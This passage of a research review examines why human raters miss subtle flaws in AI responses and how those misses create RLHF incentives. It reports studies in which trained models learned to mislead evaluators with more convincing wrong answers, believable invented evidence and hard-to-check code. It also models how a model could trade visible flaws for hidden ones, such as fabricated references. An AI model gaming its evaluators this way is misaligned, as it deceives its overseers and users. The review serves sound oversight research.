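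These experiments used visual displays, so applying their results to AI text is an inference. Some flaws in AI output are also common. Wu and colleagues' raters found information missing from 75% of answers. But a strong model may seldom make a dangerous factual error, so an experiment that plants one in half of its responses could overestimate the share of such errors that raters would catch in routine work.

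### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

A searcher can miss a rare target because she requires more evidence before reporting it, or because she quits before looking at it. Early quitting should reduce measured sensitivity, as it did for the hypothetical rater who reached only half of the flaws. Caruso and colleagues' data are consistent with at most a small drop in sensitivity, so a stricter criterion for reporting probably explains more of the effect than early quitting. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reaches a similar conclusion about searches of dynamic displays.

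Inattention may also make raters miss rare flaws. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

Early quitting could still be a problem for raters who get no feedback. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, controlled how soon people found targets by tracking their eyes and secretly making targets appear near where they were looking. The average time people took to find a target affected how long they kept searching when there was none. If most of the flaws a rater finds are misspellings that she notices within seconds, she might learn to stop before she reaches the inconsistencies.

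The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. Searchers then found more rare targets in the other trials but also raised more false alarms. A developer could do the same with batches of responses that contain known flaws, if the extra false alarms are acceptable.

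### After the first flaw

For more than 50 years, radiologists have studied a tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. They called it "satisfaction of search", which implies that the searcher is satisfied and stops. Cognitive scientists renamed it "subsequent search misses" (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*), which leaves the cause open.

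*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast, where a mammogram showed a dense mass. A later CT scan found a second tumour in her left breast. When doctors went back to the mammogram, they saw a faint sign of the second tumour that they had overlooked.

People can miss a second target for reasons unrelated to finding the first, so researchers have to compare how often people find it with how often they find the same kind of target on its own. In *Great expectations*, people found both targets in about 55% of the displays that contained two. They would have done the same without any interference if they had found each target 74% of the time, independently of the other.

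Early tests of whether people stop searching too soon gave mixed results. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a new test in which people looked for semi-transparent faces hidden in photographs of natural scenes. Each scene contained an easily visible face, a faint face, or one of each. Hollingworth and colleagues report evidence that people ended some searches too soon.

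In AI output, a rater who notices a broken table might similarly miss an invented reference. A rater who gives only one verdict has little reason to keep looking after finding a serious flaw, because another would not change her answer. Stopping early does no harm if the developer only wants to reject bad responses. But if the developer also counts the reported flaws, subtle ones will seem rarer than they are, especially in responses that contain obvious ones. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole image before concentrating on the main finding, and raters could read the whole response before marking anything.

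### Detection over a long watch

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments on how long people can keep watching for rare signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular jumps and reported the occasional double jump. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but that urging people to pay attention made no difference.

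Researchers still disagree about what declines over a session. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they become less able to detect them. A 1995 review by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to detect signals, fell in most of them. Thomson and colleagues later argued that some of these falls could be artefacts of very low false alarm rates.

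For example, if an observer's d′ stays at 4 while her c rises from 0.5 to 1, her hit rate falls from 93% to 84%. Her underlying false alarm rate also falls, from 0.6% to 0.1%, but with only 100 non-signals in each period, she may raise no false alarms in either. Researchers often replace a count of zero with half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. Her measured d′ would then fall from 4.1 to 3.6, although she had only become more cautious. Some recent analyses instead attribute part of the decline to lapses, when the observer briefly stops attending to the task.

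Mackworth's results may not apply directly to raters, because a double jump of the clock hand is over in an instant, while a wrong date stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over a monitoring session when the signals persist. A tired rater can still miss the date by skimming or stopping early, but measuring how often this happens requires records from rating work.

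### Speed and agreement in annotation work

The best such records come from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After a training batch, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each, and the software recorded the time of every label.

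As students labelled tweets, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The faster pace does not seem to explain the fall in agreement, because the two changes happened at different times. Speed increased most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

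Agreement varied much more with the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and standards. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period. But the long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, which the students did around deadlines and the end of the semester, so declining effort may have caused the gaps, rather than the reverse. Agreement of 0.98 on sentiment is also surprisingly high. Students who labelled the same tweets within a minute of each other may have discussed some of them, though they could not see each other's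 labels in the software.

Abdulmumin and colleagues also checked whether the students were labelling inattentively. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. This is weak evidence of inattention, because randomly ordered labels in the final dataset's proportions would produce runs of about 1.6. A batch with more tweets of one kind would also have longer runs, even if the students read every tweet carefully.

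*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a smaller project, found little sign of fatigue. Seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories over seven days. Their pace stayed fairly steady, and four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Each pair contained about 1,000 words, so this student must have read at more than 550 words a minute, not counting the time spent making six choices about each pair. The researchers kept this student's answers, partly because removing them changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. That small change does not show that the student read carefully, because the seven students agreed so little that removing any one of them would have a limited effect.

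### Order effects and the rater's state

The items a rater has just seen can change her standards. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. By the same logic, a mildly flawed response could look good after several terrible ones. Showing items to each rater in a different random order prevents the same items from always benefiting from what came before them, but it adds disagreement between raters.

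Raters' standards can also drift steadily during a session. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. The effect was statistically significant but small. Hate speech has no agreed correct labels, as *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) points out, so it is unclear whether the annotators were missing more offensive statements or raising fewer false alarms.

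Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress could have a similar effect on whole groups of raters, who may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation when under sustained strain. If a share f of judgements comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a comforting response by δ, the average preference for such responses shifts by fδ. If 20% of judgements are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce this shift.

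Shared conditions would also make raters' judgements less independent. With N raters in groups of n, and a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of effectively independent raters is

N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, this is only 48.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a method for testing it, but no data from raters. Their planned pilot would measure how comforting three versions of an open model are across 200 prompts, but it could not show why they differ. A direct test would need companies' records of what each rater saw and chose over time.

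### What a second pass adds

A second rater can catch flaws that the first one missed for any of these reasons. If each rater independently finds 60% of flaws, both miss 16% (40% × 40%), so together they find 84%.

Two raters together find fewer flaws if they share blind spots. Suppose 30% of the flaws are ones that neither rater can recognise, perhaps because they are factual errors the raters can't check, and each rater independently finds six in seven of the rest. Each finds 60% of all the flaws, but together they find only 69%. Adding more raters of the same kind would not raise the total above 70%.

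If each rater wrongly reports 10% of sound responses, and the developer accepts a report from either, the false alarm rate also rises, to 19%. A single rater could also catch more flaws by reporting ones she is less sure of. With the same sensitivity and a 19% false alarm rate, she would catch about 74% of them, so the second independent look accounts for only the remaining 10 points of the rise from 60% to 84%.

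Developers can remove some false alarms by having another person adjudicate the cases where raters disagree. But an adjudicator who sees only disagreements never sees the flaws that both raters miss. In the independent example, the raters disagree about 48% of the flaws and both miss 16%. In the example with shared blind spots, they both miss 31%.

Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second searcher helps. Having two people search together was one of the failed remedies for the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. But people who search together may influence each other, so their searches are not independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases with known targets was no more effective than having two people screen each case.

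### Factual errors in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested what a first pass misses in chatbot answers to medical questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged it section by section. GPT-5 also looked for factual errors.

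Cecil and Freedman sent adjudicators 834 of the 1,741 sections that contained claims, mostly because the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Medical experts and professional fact checkers adjudicated the sections separately.

| | According to medical experts | According to fact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that an individual annotator found | 21% | 20% |
| Errors that GPT-5 found | 71% | 80% |
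| Annotators' reports that were correct | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5's reports that were correct | 90% | 90% |

The annotators missed about four in five errors, although errors were not rare. The medical experts found errors in about 40% of the sections, while the annotators reported them in about 10%. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 2%, a d′ of about 1.2 and a criterion (c) of about 1.4. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would be about 0.3. The annotators may have given the chatbots the benefit of the doubt, or never checked many of the claims. Raters who miss most errors and get no feedback will also think that errors are rare, which could make them less likely to report the next one.

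The true hit rate might be higher or lower than 20%. Most errors that nobody suspected never reached the adjudicators, so the annotators may have missed more. But the adjudicators read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, which may have persuaded them to see errors that weren't there. They also counted some problems, such as missing information, that the annotators' instructions excluded.

The adjudicators' verdicts are not a firm standard either. When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but they judged so many sections to be wrong that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. Cecil and Freedman say their method cannot separate real differences of opinion from mistakes, including those due to fatigue.

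They then applied the same process to MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbots' medical answers. Adjudicators judged that 78% of the sections flagged by GPT-5 but not by the original experts contained errors. Some of these errors were minor or outside MedExpert's scope, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

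An incomplete first pass can also make a good error detector look inaccurate. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 only on sections where all the annotators agreed, and the annotators had found errors in just six of those. By that standard, only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct, compared with 90% after adjudication. The 90% figure somewhat favors GPT-5, because the model had helped choose which sections the adjudicators saw. New runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model, whose reports the adjudicators had not reviewed, scored lower but still found far more of the errors than an individual annotator did.

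## How missed flaws enter model training

When developers train a model on human ratings, a flaw lowers the model's score only if raters catch it. If raters catch nearly every misspelling but few factual errors, training penalizes misspellings much more than factual errors. A model's score can rise if it replaces flaws that raters notice with flaws that they miss.

### How uneven detection becomes an incentive

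Suppose that raters deduct one point for each flaw they catch. If a response contains n_k flaws of type k, and raters catch each of them with probability q_k, the expected deduction is the sum over all types:

expected penalty = Σ q_k n_k

The table applies this to the invented rater who takes an average of 10 seconds to find a surface flaw and 180 seconds to find a factual error. The last column shows how the expected score changes when a response has one fewer surface flaw and three more factual errors.

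| Time per response | Surface flaws caught | Factual errors caught | Factual errors that cost as much as one surface flaw | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 95.0% | 15.4% | 6.2 | +0.49 |
| 60 s | 99.8% | 28.3% | 3.5 | +0.15 |
| 180 s | 100% | 63.2% | 1.6 | −0.90 |

When raters have 60 seconds, the surface flaw lowers the score by 0.998 points and the three factual errors together lower it by 0.85, so replacing the surface flaw with the errors raises the score although it makes the response worse. When raters have 180 seconds, the same replacement lowers the score by 0.90.

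Even with 30-second reviews, a factual error lowers the expected score, so training never rewards errors in themselves. But it can reward a hidden flaw that helps the model avoid a visible one. For example, a model without a source for its claim can omit the reference, which a rater who asked for one will notice, or invent one, which the rater may not check.

The calculation assumes that raters deduct the same amount for every kind of flaw and never penalise a flaw that isn't there. The first assumption matters at 60 seconds, where the gain disappears if raters deduct 1.2 points for a factual error instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' average deduction. A reward model that can't detect factual errors would penalise them even less than hurried raters do.

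Finally, it assumes that detection rates stay the same during training, which is unlikely. Suppose that half of a model's factual errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that raters catch 50% of the obvious errors and 6% of the subtle ones, or 28% overall. Training will penalize the obvious errors most. If it eliminates them, raters will catch only 6% of the remaining errors, even if they are as careful as before.

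Comparisons can create the same incentive. Suppose one response has a misspelling and another has three factual errors. A rater picks the response in which she finds fewer flaws and tosses a coin if they tie. She picks the one with three factual errors 59% of the time when she has 60 seconds per response, and 18% of the time when she has 180 seconds.

Adding raters and taking a majority vote makes the 60-second result worse. If 101 raters vote independently, the majority favours the response with three factual errors about 96% of the time, because voting averages out random mistakes but not a tendency the raters share. Pooling the flaws that raters find works better. Three independent raters with 60 seconds each would together find 63% of the factual errors, as many as one rater with 180 seconds.

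### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on imperfect judgements makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

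They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) with three different rewards:

- For questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments.
- A second reward model for questions learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers.
- For code, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

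Evaluators then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per output and could consult the passage. For code, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All judgements that were mistaken, before | All judgements that were mistaken, after |
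|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Code, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approving a wrong output means missing a flaw, so the evaluators' hit rate in the first row fell from 59% to 35%. Their overall error rate in that row was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rate for wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates covered the same problems. Total approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

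The evaluators seem to have put as much effort into judging output written after RLHF as into judging earlier output. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and averaged 558 seconds on programs written after RLHF compared with 540 on earlier ones. Most evaluators made more mistakes on the output written after RLHF (71% and 76% of them on questions, and 90% on code).

The reward for code was an extreme case of uneven detection because it registered every bug that the two simplest tests exposed and no others. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the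 full set.

Trained models also wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made the programs harder to check by reading. When the models answered questions incorrectly, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable than before training. The earlier model sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators could catch without consulting the passage.

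In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models only for correct outputs. The models then gave more correct outputs, and approval of wrong ones rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the mistakes became more convincing because of what was rewarded, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

These results don't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the time limits were the same before and after training and applied only to the people who evaluated the models. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the code reward used no raters. The evaluators' three-minute limit was short for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. More time might have reduced their mistakes both before and after training, but nobody tested whether it would have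 narrowed the difference between the two.

### The dispute over the training runs

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code behind the experiment and found two serious problems with the question task. One was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded right but not whether it matched the text.

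The model in training saw little of the passage either, because the software cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model that guessed on those and answered all the others correctly would be right only about 57% of the time, so accuracy had little room to rise, whatever the reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

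They then ran a corrected version of the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

Chandna and colleagues separated these changes by keeping the newer model but withholding the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though both original problems were back. This contradicts their statement that those two problems entirely explain the exploitation of the reward, so the newer model or the prompting must have mattered too.

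Chandna and colleagues also used a narrow test for exploitation. They looked for rising reward with falling accuracy, but the original claim was that approval rose while accuracy barely changed. A model that stays near chance while its reward rises may still be learning to make wrong answers more convincing. They could not check for this without human evaluators, and they did not repeat the human study. They also did not run a corrected version with the other question reward or with code.

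The original team replied that the missing passages were part of the design. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long text, so a reward model without the passage simulates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading AI developers may still have to shorten them. They stand by their description of the misleading behaviour as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

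The reply is partly right about the reward model. Before RLHF, evaluators who had the passage and three minutes got 41% to 43% of their judgements on questions wrong, which is not much better than guessing. But raters' lack of time doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model during training. If the model cannot find the right answer, it can raise its reward only by producing a better argument for whichever answer it gives.

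The human results are still valid for these models, because evaluators did approve many more of their wrong outputs. But they are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. The criticism applies less to the coding result, since the software shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, the software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read.

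*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test about advising customers, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This fits the idea that a model can please its evaluators while becoming less reliable, but the experiment did not vary how long evaluators looked at responses or what help they had.

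### Why the usual checks may miss the problem

Developers commonly test a reward model by comparing its choices with human judgements held out of its training data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out in their work on stressed raters that this test cannot reveal a bias that affects both the training and the held-out judgements. It also cannot reveal flaws that all the raters miss. In the 60-second comparison above, a reward model that always favours the response with three factual errors would agree with 59% of the judgements. One that always favours the better response would agree with only 41%, so the developer would keep the worse model.

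Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If raters would favour the better response 80% of the time, and a fault reverses 30% of their choices at random, 62% of the recorded choices still favour the better response. The random replays on compar:IA have a large effect on individual votes, but they would mostly add this kind of noise to training data. They would create a lasting bias only if some models or types of answer appeared all at once more often than others.

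Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of human comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a share of the pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping 16% of the pairs for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. A developer who looked only at accuracy could overlook much of this damage.

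When Wu reversed the labels on 30% of pairs, the smaller reward model's preferences flipped in 40% of cases if the reversed pairs were close calls, but in only 23% if they were easy ones. Subtle flaws probably matter more in close calls, where neither response looks obviously bad, so missing them may do more harm than the overall error rate suggests. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed.

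Asking raters to explain their choices may not help developers find the mistakes. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses, then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. One praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The result shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a rater found a real difference. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, and real rating platforms do not switch responses in this way.

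### What better rating conditions change

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether better conditions for raters improve training. The researchers retrained an existing reward model on extra data that people had checked in one of three ways. The same people worked on three separate sets of comparisons with a similar mix of tasks.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
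|---|---|---|
| No extra human-checked data | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In the last condition, raters had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They could ask AI assistants for help but had to make the final judgement themselves. In the incentive model, these tools raise the detection rate for errors that are not visible in the response.

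Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the three sets of comparisons produced reward models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided judgements could therefore be due to differences in the data, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to explain that way. It is less clear which part of the procedure helped. The AI assistants may have contributed some of the improvement. Raters who have to search for facts probably also spend longer on each pair, and the experiment did not vary time separately.

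The scores also measure the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. Liu and colleagues note that a reward model that does better on a popular test doesn't always do better on other tests or train a better model. They averaged scores from several tests, which makes the result more convincing but does not show that the final model would make fewer factual errors.

Excluding unreliable raters can change the training data too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They suggest that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they compared raters, not time limits. A rater can also be consistent but wrong, for instance by never checking references.

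No one seems to have published an experiment that trained otherwise identical models on judgements made under different time limits or displays. It is therefore still an inference that a rater's time limit affects a model's behaviour. Wen and colleagues' control experiment supports this inference in the extreme case where the reward is always right, but it doesn't show how much an extra minute per response would help.

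### How much training still depends on human judgement

In 2026, human ratings are one of several sources of reward, and developers reveal little about how much each source contributes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, says that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It does not say how many judgements the workers make or how much those judgements affect the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used after the model's initial training, but does not give its share.

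The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved further away from human ratings. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company uses simple rules and test cases to reward answers on tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with an AI judge that follows written rubrics. The same model produces and judges the answers, and DeepSeek trains it to do both. People still contribute, but only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

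Other developers reuse old human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a publicly documented training method, ends with a stage called RLHF that uses no new human ratings. This stage takes prompts from an existing dataset and scores the answers with one of the reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. If the people who checked that reward model's data in 2025 missed a type of flaw, their misses could still affect models trained years later by developers who never see the rating form. *Rufus-Air* runs this stage last to limit how long the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, and it penalises long answers.

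Cost is a major reason for using AI judges. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue for much less money, though many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that filtering comparisons with AI judges alone improved their reward model by only 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Newer judges may do better, as GPT-5 found far more of the errors in medical answers than Cecil and Freedman's individual annotators did.

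Uneven detection creates the same incentive when rewards are automated. A set of tests catches only the bugs it covers, as with the two-test reward for code, and an AI judge misses some kinds of flaw more often than others. The same formula applies, with the judge's detection rates in place of the raters'. A developer can measure those rates by planting known flaws, which is far cheaper with an AI judge than with people.

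AI judges can also miss the same flaws as human raters if developers use human ratings to train them or to decide which judge is best. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a bias that started with raters could then pass from model to model without further human involvement, making its origin harder to trace.
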